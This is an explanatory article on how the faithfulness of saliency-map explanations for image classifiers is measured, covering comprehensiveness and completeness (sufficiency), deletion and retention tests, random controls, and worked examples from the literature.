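# Faithfulness metrics for visual explanations: comprehensiveness and completeness

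## What a visual explanation claims and how the claim can be tested

A visual explanation marks the parts of an image that a machine-learning model supposedly relied on for its output. It is usually a heatmap laid over the image, with the warmest colours on the parts that supposedly mattered most. Developers use these explanations to check that a model has learned something sensible, and in medical imaging they appear beside automated readings of scans. An explanation can be wrong about what the model relied on, and the error may not be visible in the picture. Faithfulness metrics are numerical tests for this error. Two of them, comprehensiveness and completeness, measure how the model's output changes when part of the image is removed.

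### Classifier scores

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "husky", "wolf" or "goldfish". For an image $I$ the network computes one raw number per class, the logit $S_c(I)$, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

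$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit.

Papers on explanation use "score" for either the logit or the probability, but the probability of a class can change when its logit does not. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "wolf" a logit of 3 and "husky" a logit of 1, so the probability of "wolf" is 0.88. If covering part of the image lowers the "husky" logit to −1 and leaves the "wolf" logit at 3, the probability of "wolf" rises to 0.98. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, track the probability instead, so a fall in the score in one paper may not be comparable with a fall in another.

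### Attribution maps

An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) gives every pixel or region a number for how much it supposedly contributed to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input. A map therefore applies to one model, one image and, with most methods, one class. Petsiuk and colleagues ran ResNet50, a standard classifier, on a photograph of several sheep in which it also detected a cow. Their separate maps for the two classes indicated that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and took the black one for a cow.

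Gradient-based methods measure how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, so they approximate it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$. The absolute values of these derivatives form the map, and a single backward pass computes them all.

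Class-activation methods use a coarser grid deep inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to it, add the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. For VGG, a common network at the time, the resulting map has only 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph.

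Perturbation-based methods alter the image many times and record the network's outputs, without using its internals. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides the image into superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels of similar colour or texture. It greys out random selections of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, counting the least altered images most heavily. The fitted model gives each superpixel a weight. RISE multiplies the image by random masks and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible.

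Attention-based methods apply to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches (a 14 × 14 grid in the common ViT-B/16 model) and passes information between them according to computed attention weights. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the final classification. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout often highlights irrelevant patches and produces the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) is more favorable, arguing that rollout reflects how the transformer routes information more closely than gradient methods do.

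Different explanation methods can produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they measure slightly different things. Derivative-based methods measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, while methods that grey out superpixels measure the effect of losing a whole region. But a user who sees one heatmap usually wants to know what the model relied on, and needs a way to tell whether the heatmap is a good guide to that.

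Researchers generally test a map by first turning it into a highlighted region, the part of the image that the explanation selects. They usually rank the pixels by value and take the top *k* per cent. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 10 per cent is about 5,000 pixels; on a 14 × 14 grid of patches, it is about 20 patches. Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5 per cent of pixels as the starting point for outlining an object. Selvaraju and colleagues located objects by keeping everything above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, so the size of the region can vary greatly between images. Both methods discard information. For example, two maps with very different values but the same ranking give the same top 10 per cent, so any test of that region will treat them as equal.

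Some model behavior cannot be shown on a map of image regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no choice of superpixels expresses it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should distinguish two qualities they often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

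An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much the two qualities can differ. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. It therefore classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

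A map explaining that mistake could highlight the dog's face and body, where a person would look to tell the breeds apart. This map would look right but be unfaithful, because the classifier ignored the animal. A map that highlighted the snow and left the dog blank would be faithful, even though it would look like a malfunction.

LIME produced the map that highlighted the snow, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. It also suggests a risk, because students shown maps that neatly covered the animals would probably have trusted a worthless classifier more.

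The classifier in that experiment was contrived, but Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a model they had trained on image-search results to distinguish doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The maps were useful because they exposed the shortcut, but anyone grading them by how sensible they looked would have marked them down.

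Explanations that look good can also differ in how well they do on tests. Poolpol and colleagues compared seven ways of explaining a classifier of breast MRI scans. On malignant cases, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, as a radiologist would hope, but the methods scored quite differently when the experimenters removed the highlighted areas.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) relay the point that an odd-looking map may reflect either a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that people cannot tell which by looking at it. Yet of the 312 papers in their review that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

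### Testing without an answer key

For ordinary image classifiers, nobody has a record of which regions the model really used in each image, so the map cannot be checked against one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the basic reason, which is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The same problem arises when people are asked to annotate the correct regions.

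Many papers have scored maps against the outlines that people have drawn around objects in datasets. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this rewards agreement with the annotator. A network may detect cows partly by the grass they stand on, or cars by the road. A map that correctly highlights the road then gets a lower score because the road lies outside the outline of the car.

An explanation can be checked against a known answer only in special cases. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that could use at most ten words for any one document, so the words they used were known, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them. An image network combines thousands of pixels through many layers, so there is no such list to check against. Even for the husky classifier, which was built deliberately, its makers could describe the cue only roughly, as snow or a light background at the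 bottom, and they inferred this from its predictions on new photographs. An attribution map that highlighted the snow would not settle which description was right, because, as *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) argues, such maps show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there.

Most researchers test a visual explanation by changing the input and observing how the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as claims that some parts of the input matter more than others, and such claims can be checked this way. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) already covered portions of an image to find out which ones the classification depended on. Selvaraju and colleagues used this kind of masking as a reference because the correct explanation was unknown. They masked patches across 2,510 images, recorded the change in score for each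 patch, and compared the results with several kinds of map. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the masking results was 0.254, against 0.168 for an earlier gradient method, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. It was more faithful by that measure, but 0.254 is weak agreement, and the map ranks many patches high that the masking ranks low.

Comprehensiveness and completeness apply the same idea to the highlighted region as a whole. Deletion removes only that region, and comprehensiveness is how far the score then falls. Retention removes everything else, and completeness (usually called sufficiency in research on text) is how much of the original score remains. Both can be measured without human judgement about where the evidence should be, and neither is limited to classifiers. *Saliency-R1* (2026) removes and restores 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels shown to a model that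 answers in sentences, and measures how probable the model's original response remains.

The two maps of the husky in the snow should give different results. For the map that highlights the dog, deleting the dog should barely change the "wolf" score, while keeping only the dog should make the score drop sharply. The results should be reversed for the map that highlights the snow.

Both tests, and therefore these predictions, assume that removing a region removes the information it held and changes nothing else. A change in the score is evidence about the region only if this assumption holds. But every pixel in a digital image must have some value, so removing the snow means replacing it with something else, and the classifier will process the replacement like any other part of the picture. If the replacement is white, the image still has a light background at the bottom, and this classifier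 will probably still answer "wolf".

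## Deleting the highlighted region: comprehensiveness

Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's score falls after the deletion of the region that an explanation highlights. The experimenter runs the classifier on the intact image $x$ and notes the class $c$ with the highest score. An explanation method produces a map for that class, and the top-ranked part of the map becomes the region $R$. The experimenter then overwrites $R$, runs the same classifier on the altered image and reads the score of class $c$ again. Comprehensiveness is the difference:

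$$\mathrm{COMP}(x, R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus R), \qquad c = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog, and the map highlights the dog's head. Greying out the head lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If the map had highlighted a patch of sky instead, and greying it out had lowered the probability only to 0.89, comprehensiveness would be 0.01. Comprehensiveness is negative when deleting the region raises the probability, for example because the region contained evidence for a rival class.

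Both scores must be for the same class. After the head is deleted, the top class may be "malamute" at 0.45, and subtracting that from the original 0.90 would compare the scores of two different breeds.

### From words to pixels

The measure comes from research on text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer, and proposed ways to score the passages that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness tests whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction. If it did, nothing left in the text should support the answer, and the model's score for that answer should collapse. By that standard, the dog's head is a partial success, because the remaining 0.35 is far more than a classifier with hundreds of classes would give "husky" by chance. Some of the evidence is probably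 elsewhere in the picture.

Words can be literally deleted from a text because language models accept inputs of varying length. With images, the experimenter has to replace the pixels with other values, called a fill. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this explicit by writing comprehensiveness with a "Replace" function where ERASER uses deletion. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine fills on a vision transformer and found that deletion scores depended too much on the fill to be reliable.

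ERASER's formula also assumes that the explanation is a definite set of words, but most methods give every word or pixel a number, so researchers have to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the average number of words that people had marked as evidence in the same dataset. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) objects that this approach can't set a cut-off where nobody has marked evidence, and that scores can't be compared between datasets with different cut-offs. Image datasets rarely come with marked evidence, so researchers mostly pick round percentages for them.

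DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the fall in score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, a procedure they adapted from earlier work on heatmaps. Later papers adopted the idea, but some use a different formula. If every deletion took the score from 1 to 0, the ERASER formula would give 0.83, because it counts an extra step with nothing deleted. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) prints a formula for its language models that would give 0.60 in the same case.

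Some image papers avoid the cut-off by using soft deletion. They scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and darken each pixel in proportion to its value, so a pixel with a value of 1 turns black and one with a value of 0.5 loses half its brightness. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, use soft deletion to measure what they call necessity. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports a related measure, Average Drop in Deletion. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, describe it as masking the salient areas and recording the change in the score of the originally predicted class. Soft deletion uses the values in the map as well as their order. But a half-darkened dog is still easy to recognise, so a small fall in the score may only mean that the map had few high values.

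Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, changed the measure more thoroughly. They were concerned that a classifier may do worse on an altered image simply because the image looks unlike its training data, whichever pixels are missing. They therefore set the top $q$ per cent of pixels in every test image to the median pixel value of the test set and computed the classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{map}}(q)$. Then they did the same with a random $q$ per cent of the pixels, which gave $A_{\text{rand}}(q)$. Their continuous version of comprehensiveness is the gap between the two, averaged over ERASER's five percentages:

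$$\mathrm{COMP}_{\text{cont}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{q \in \{1, 5, 10, 20, 50\}} \left[ A_{\text{rand}}(q) - A_{\text{map}}(q) \right]$$

If accuracy averages 60 per cent after deleting the top-ranked pixels and 85 per cent after deleting random pixels, the result is 0.25. Because this version uses accuracy, it scores a whole test set rather than a single image.

The subtraction cancels the effect of the odd-looking image only if both deletions make it equally odd, which is doubtful for MNIST, one of the datasets that Stammer and colleagues used. MNIST consists of handwritten digits on a black background. Most pixels are black, so the median is presumably black too, and "deleting" a background pixel doesn't change it. Most of a random deletion would then have no effect, whereas deleting the digit's pixels would erase the digit. A map that merely traced the digit would score well even if it contained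 no information about the model.

Deletion is easier with vision transformers because they already divide the image into patches. The experimenter can delete whole patches and count them to measure the area removed. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) sets patches to zero in images with a 14 × 14 grid, where 100 of the 196 patches cover 51 per cent of the picture. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) zeroes all 196 patches one by one, in the order that the map gives.

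In a transformer, the experimenter can also remove a patch without filling it in, by blocking attention to it so that none of its information reaches the rest of the network. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compared this with setting the patch to zero. Both worked about equally well after the model had extra training on incomplete images, which became necessary as more patches were removed. This training is a problem for a faithfulness test, though, because the retrained model is no longer quite the one that the map explains.

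In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) applied comprehensiveness to models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in a sentence. He deleted the features that mattered most for generating the explanation and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. He tested image and text separately, replacing visual features with zeros and words with a padding symbol. A large fall suggests that the answer and the explanation relied on the same parts of the input.

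### Probabilities, logits and classes

A probability near 1 changes little when the logits change, which can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "husky" a logit 6 higher than "wolf", and the dog's ears and muzzle each contribute 3 to that gap. Deleting the ears lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.998 to 0.953, a fall of 0.045. Deleting the muzzle as well lowers it to 0.5, a further fall of 0.453. The two parts contribute equally to the gap, but deleting only one of them would make it seem almost irrelevant. Measuring the change in logits avoids this problem, but logits have no fixed scale, so an average over many images may mostly reflect the few with large logits.

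The probability a model gives a class also depends on the scores of the other classes. Xuan and colleagues computed necessity maps, based on the fall in probability, for a network that identifies bird species. The maps highlighted the belted belly in images that the network labelled "belted kingfisher" and the red belly in those it labelled "ringed kingfisher". The heads, which look alike in the two species, appeared in separate maps of what was sufficient for the prediction. This makes sense if deleting the head lowers both species' scores about equally, while deleting the belly lets the other species score higher. A deletion test on probabilities therefore tends to find the features that distinguish a class from those it is most easily confused with, which may be only some of the features the model uses to recognise it.

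The score can also compare the target class with a specific competing class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the logit of "basenji" (a dog breed) minus the logit of "Siamese cat". A region then counts only to the extent that it favours one animal over the other. However, the difference doesn't change if both logits fall by the same amount, even if a third class overtakes them.

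Some measures divide the fall by the original score. One is Average Drop, which keeps the salient areas, whereas Average Drop in Deletion removes them. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) gives a formula for Average Drop in which any rise in the score counts as zero. Dividing can reverse a comparison. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 is 0.55, or 61 per cent, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.05 is only 0.35, but 88 per cent. Without division, an image on which the model was unsure can never show a large fall, because the score cannot drop by more than its original value. The same difficulty arises between models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) argues that deletion results from models with differently calibrated outputs are not directly comparable, and normalises them first.

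The choice of class matters whenever the model is wrong. Suppose the classifier that mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf gave "wolf" 0.80 and "husky" 0.20. If deleting the snow lowers "wolf" to 0.30, "husky" rises to 0.70. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 for the predicted class and −0.50 for the true one. The map correctly identified the snow, so the score should be positive. DeYoung and colleagues define the measure using the predicted class. With the true class, the score would depend on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the explanation.

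Practice still varies. Stammer and colleagues compare predictions with the true labels, and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) defines a soft version of comprehensiveness for text using the true class. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion results for both classes separately. Xuan and colleagues avoid the issue by testing only images the model classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that people may most want explained.

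### Changes of decision

An experimenter can also check whether the model's decision changes, rather than how far its score falls. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures. They studied agents that find their way through a building by following written instructions, and erased the words that an explanation ranked highest, but no part of what the agent saw. Their "decision flip without rationale" is 1 if the agent then chooses a different action and 0 otherwise, so the average over many decisions is the share that flipped.

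A flip is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how a model scales its scores, but it depends heavily on how close the decision was. With two classes, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the decision, while a much larger fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. With a thousand classes, "husky" may still rank first at 0.35. A flip is therefore weak evidence about a single image, and flips work better as a supplement to the fall in score than as a replacement.

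### Area and the random control

Deleting more of the image usually lowers the model's predicted probability more. If an explanation highlights the whole photograph, the experimenter deletes everything and leaves a plain grey rectangle. A classifier with a thousand classes will typically give "husky" a tiny probability on that rectangle, say 0.001, so comprehensiveness is 0.899 out of a possible 0.90. The explanation gets a nearly perfect score without identifying which parts of the photograph the model relied on.

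Any comparison between methods therefore has to control the area of the deleted region. Taking the top 10 per cent of every map keeps the area equal, whereas a threshold at a fixed fraction of each map's maximum selects a larger region from a diffuse map than from a concentrated one. Soft deletion has the same problem, because it removes more of the image when a map has higher values throughout.

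Xuan and colleagues deal with area by division. Their necessity score is

$$N = \frac{f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus R)}{f_c(x) \times \text{area}(R)}$$

where the area is the share of pixels with a non-zero value in the map. If the husky's head fills 10 per cent of the photograph, it scores 0.61 / 0.10 = 6.1, while the whole image scores about 1. But division overcorrects. Suppose a single patch, one of 196, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85. It scores 10.9 and beats the head easily, although the model still recognises the dog with hardly any loss of confidence. Xuan and colleagues also divide a flip rate by area, after adding random noise to the highlighted region, and the same preference for small regions applies there.

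Another approach is to fix the drop in score and find the smallest deletion that produces it. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) does something similar for classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples. It measures the drop in similarity to one such example and deletes at most 2 per cent of the image. With one explanation method, deleting 0.5 per cent had the same effect as a larger deletion with another method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a simpler scheme that deletes a box around the map's centre of mass. Using a constant box size controls the deleted area, but if the map highlights two dogs at opposite edges of a photograph, the box may cover the grass between them instead.

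Even at equal area, the fall on its own is hard to interpret, because deleting almost anything does some damage. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* notes that convolutional networks perform poorly after losing a random half of the image. A large fall at 50 per cent is thus weak evidence that the map chose the right half. The natural comparison is a random region of the same area:

$$\text{excess} = \mathrm{COMP}(x, R) - \text{average of } \mathrm{COMP}(x, R_{\text{rand}}), \qquad |R_{\text{rand}}| = |R|$$

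The 0.55 drop in score from deleting the husky's head is large if deleting random regions of the same size lowers the score by 0.10 on average, but if that average is 0.50, the head matters barely more to the score than a random region.

DeYoung and colleagues included such a control, averaged over ten random rankings of the words, and their results show how much it can matter. These are their comprehensiveness scores on three of the datasets:

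| How the words were ranked | Film reviews | Fact checking (FEVER) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| At random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

All three methods beat the random ranking on these datasets, but attention weights do so only narrowly on fact checking, with 0.037 against 0.034. Their lead is 0.024 on the sentence pairs and 0.071 on the film reviews, although their scores on the two are fairly close, at 0.105 and 0.129. Random deletion scores higher on the sentence pairs than on the reviews, perhaps because the pairs average only 16 words. LIME has the largest lead on all three datasets.

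Outperforming the random-deletion control by a clear margin is easier when deletions are small. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* found that, for most ways of removing patches, predictions changed little when fewer than a quarter of the patches were removed at random. A sharp fall after deleting 10 per cent is therefore informative about those particular patches. Very large deletions can hide differences between good maps, because a score that has reached its minimum cannot fall further. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off when pixels are kept instead of deleted, and methods ranked differently when few pixels were kept than over the full range.

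The random region should also resemble the highlighted one in shape, so a fairer control is to move a region of the same shape to a random position. Deleting ten per cent of the pixels at random covers the picture in specks but leaves the dog's head visible between them, while deleting the same number in one blob over the head hides it completely and leaves the rest of the picture intact.

Beating a random region is still an easy test. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlighted the centre would often pass, whatever the model had learned.

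### What high and low scores support

A high score, well above that of random regions of the same size, is evidence that the model's output depends on something in the region, but not necessarily on everything in it. If the highlighted area covered the husky's head and a piece of the wall behind it, deleting both would probably lower the model's output about as much as deleting the head alone. The score also doesn't show which property of the head mattered, because deleting the head removes its shape, colour and texture together.

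A low score has at least two explanations. The region may be irrelevant to the model, in which case the map is wrong, or other regions may carry the same evidence, as when a photograph shows two huskies and the model needs only one. Ambsdorf points out that keeping only the region helps to separate these cases. If the region alone preserves the prediction but deleting it does little harm, the map highlights real evidence but omits other evidence that would do just as well.

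*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) contains a case where duplicated evidence does not explain the low score. It ranks the patches of a ViT-B/16 model by how strongly they relate to the class token, the summary the model uses to make its prediction. Masking the highest-ranked patches, up to 70 per cent of the image, did not hurt accuracy, and at some settings raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-ranked 70 per cent cut accuracy by up to 60 per cent. If the top patches had held a second copy of the evidence, the model should have stayed accurate with them alone, but most of them turned out to be background.

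## Keeping only the highlighted region: completeness

Completeness measures how much of a model's score survives when the highlighted region is the only part of the image left. The experimenter chooses the class $c$ and the region $R$ as in a deletion test, but fills everything outside $R$ and runs the classifier on the result, $x_R$. The fall from the original score is the sufficiency gap:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(x, R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_R)$$

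A small gap means high completeness. In the husky example, the whole photograph scored 0.90 for "husky". Suppose the head alone, on a grey background, scores 0.80. The gap is then 0.10, so the head is nearly enough for the prediction. A patch of sky alone might score 0.002, which leaves a gap of 0.898.

Keeping only $R$ is the same operation as deleting everything else, so the sufficiency gap of a region equals the comprehensiveness of the rest of the image. But if the region is the top 10 per cent of pixels, keeping only the region overwrites nine tenths of the photograph, while deleting it overwrites one tenth. With nine tenths overwritten, the image hardly looks like a photograph, and the choice of fill can affect the score much more.

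Some loss is therefore likely even with a good region, and Nauta and colleagues recommend a random control here too. The head's gap of 0.10 is weak evidence that the head is a good region if husky fur fills the frame and almost any piece of it would leave a gap of 0.15.

### Which direction is better

Some papers report this quantity so that higher is better, and others so that lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues called the gap itself "sufficiency", so a low sufficiency is good in their tables, although the word suggests the opposite. A reader who sees "sufficiency: 0.10" without an arrow showing which direction is better can't tell whether the score is good or bad.

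*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) uses a version in which higher is better, and which also takes account of what the model does with an empty explanation. Applied to images, with $x_\varnothing$ for an image that is all fill, the idea is:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f_c(x_R) - f_c(x_\varnothing)}{f_c(x) - f_c(x_\varnothing)}$$

A value of 0 means that the region scored no higher than a blank picture, and 1 means that it recovered the full score. If the blank picture scores 0.001 for "husky", the head's value is 0.799 / 0.899, or 0.89.

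The correction matters most when a model has a default answer. In one of that paper's datasets, the model labels online comments as containing a personal attack or not. A model that answers "no attack" when given an empty input will also answer "no attack" when given any harmless fragment, so almost every explanation of that answer has a small gap. After the correction, the explanations for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty one. An image classifier with a "healthy" or "no defect" class probably has the same problem.

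The same paper found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating during training after the model's accuracy had settled. The same region may therefore score quite differently on two equally accurate models.

### Multiplying the image by the map

The most common retention test for images doesn't select a region at all. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiplied each pixel by its value in the map, so that pixels with high values stayed bright and the others faded towards black. They then measured the percentage drop in the score of the predicted class and averaged it over the $N$ images of a dataset:

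$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the score on the full image and $O_i$ is the score on the multiplied image. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50 per cent drop, and smaller drops are better. A companion measure, Increase in Confidence (or Average Increase), is the percentage of images whose score rose. The score can rise when the faded part of the image contained evidence for another class.

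On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 36.84 per cent, against 46.56 per cent for the older Grad-CAM. It also did better on Increase in Confidence, with the score rising on 17.05 per cent of images against 13.42 per cent. On the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower Average Drop (19.53 against 28.54 per cent), but Grad-CAM did better on Increase in Confidence (21.43 against 18.96 per cent).

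These results are weaker evidence for Grad-CAM++ than they look, because its maps are brighter. Chattopadhay and colleagues themselves note that Grad-CAM generally gives objects lower values. A brighter map fades the photograph less, and a less faded photograph is easier to classify. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* reports the average brightness of the maps alongside their drops, for the network VGG-16 on the full ImageNet validation set:

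| Method | Average value in the map | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.65% | 66.42% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 26.33% | 32.88% |
| Score-CAM | 20.27% | 26.13% |

Grad-CAM++ halves the drop, but it also reveals much more of the picture. Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM++ is more convincing, because its drop is lower even though its map is dimmer. Grad-CAM's Average Drop is also about 20 points higher here than in the original paper, which used the same network architecture and image source. Average Drops from different papers are apparently not comparable, even when the set-ups look alike.

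*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps the top 15 per cent of pixels at full strength and blacks out the rest, so every map reveals the same amount of the image and brightness has no effect.

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which explains face-recognition models, uses the name "Average Drop" for a deletion test. It inverts the map before multiplying it by the image, so the relevant features go dark and a *high* drop is good. The stated reason is that ordinary maps would leave almost the whole original image visible and score well for that alone.

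### When deletion and retention disagree

An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. The text experiments by DeYoung and colleagues, whose deletion results put all three explanation methods ahead of a random ranking, came out differently when they kept the top-ranked words instead. These are the average sufficiency gaps, where lower is better:

| How the words were ranked | Film reviews | Fact checking (FEVER) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
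|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.136 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.583 |
| At random | 0.330 | 0.122 | 0.487 |

On the sentence pairs, keeping the words with the highest attention weights did worse than keeping random words, with a gap of 0.583 against 0.487, although deleting them had done slightly more damage than deleting random ones. On fact checking, gradients also did worse than the random ranking when the selected words were kept, but better when they were deleted. LIME is the only method that does better than random on both tests on all three datasets.

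Two toy models show how such disagreements arise. The first classifies a photograph of two dogs, giving "dog" a score of 0.90 if at least one dog is visible and 0.05 otherwise. The second classifies a photograph of a bicycle, giving "bicycle" a score of 0.90 if both wheels are visible and 0.05 otherwise.

| Model | Highlighted region | Score after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Score on it alone | Sufficiency gap |
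|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either dog is enough | One dog | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Either dog is enough | Both dogs | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both wheels are needed | One wheel | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Both wheels are needed | Both wheels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |

A map showing one dog has perfect completeness but zero comprehensiveness, because the other dog still supports the prediction when the first is deleted. A map showing one wheel has no completeness but the highest comprehensiveness possible in this model. A researcher who used only deletion would therefore judge the dog map worthless and the wheel map perfect, while one who used only retention would conclude the reverse.

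Only the regions with both dogs or both wheels do well on both tests. It is better to report the two scores separately, because averaging them would give one dog and one wheel the same middling value, even though the map with one dog leaves out a substitute and the map with one wheel leaves out a part the model needs.

The sentence pairs may resemble the bicycle. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and this usually takes words from both. If an explanation picked its words mostly from one sentence, deleting them would hurt the model's prediction, but keeping only those words would give the model little to go on.

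### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets of pixels

Logicians would say that each dog is sufficient for the answer "dog" but not necessary, and that each wheel is necessary for "bicycle" but not sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn these words into exact definitions for sets of pixels. They treat every pixel as a switch that is either on, with its original value, or off, with a masking value. Their definitions concern the top class:

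- A *sufficient* explanation is a set of pixels that gives the original class when every other pixel is off.
- A *necessary* explanation is a set of pixels whose removal from the otherwise intact image changes the class.
- A *complete* explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

In each case the set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside it meets the same condition. In the dog model, each dog is a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary one is the pair. In the bicycle model, each wheel is a necessary explanation, and the only sufficient one is the pair. The sufficient and necessary sets therefore distinguish a model that needs only one of the two parts from a model that needs both, but the complete explanation doesn't, because it is the pair in both models.

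Because these definitions depend only on the predicted class, a region can pass while retaining very little of the original confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A small sufficient set still gave "washbasin" as the top class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The sufficiency gap for those pixels is 0.56, which is nearly the worst possible.

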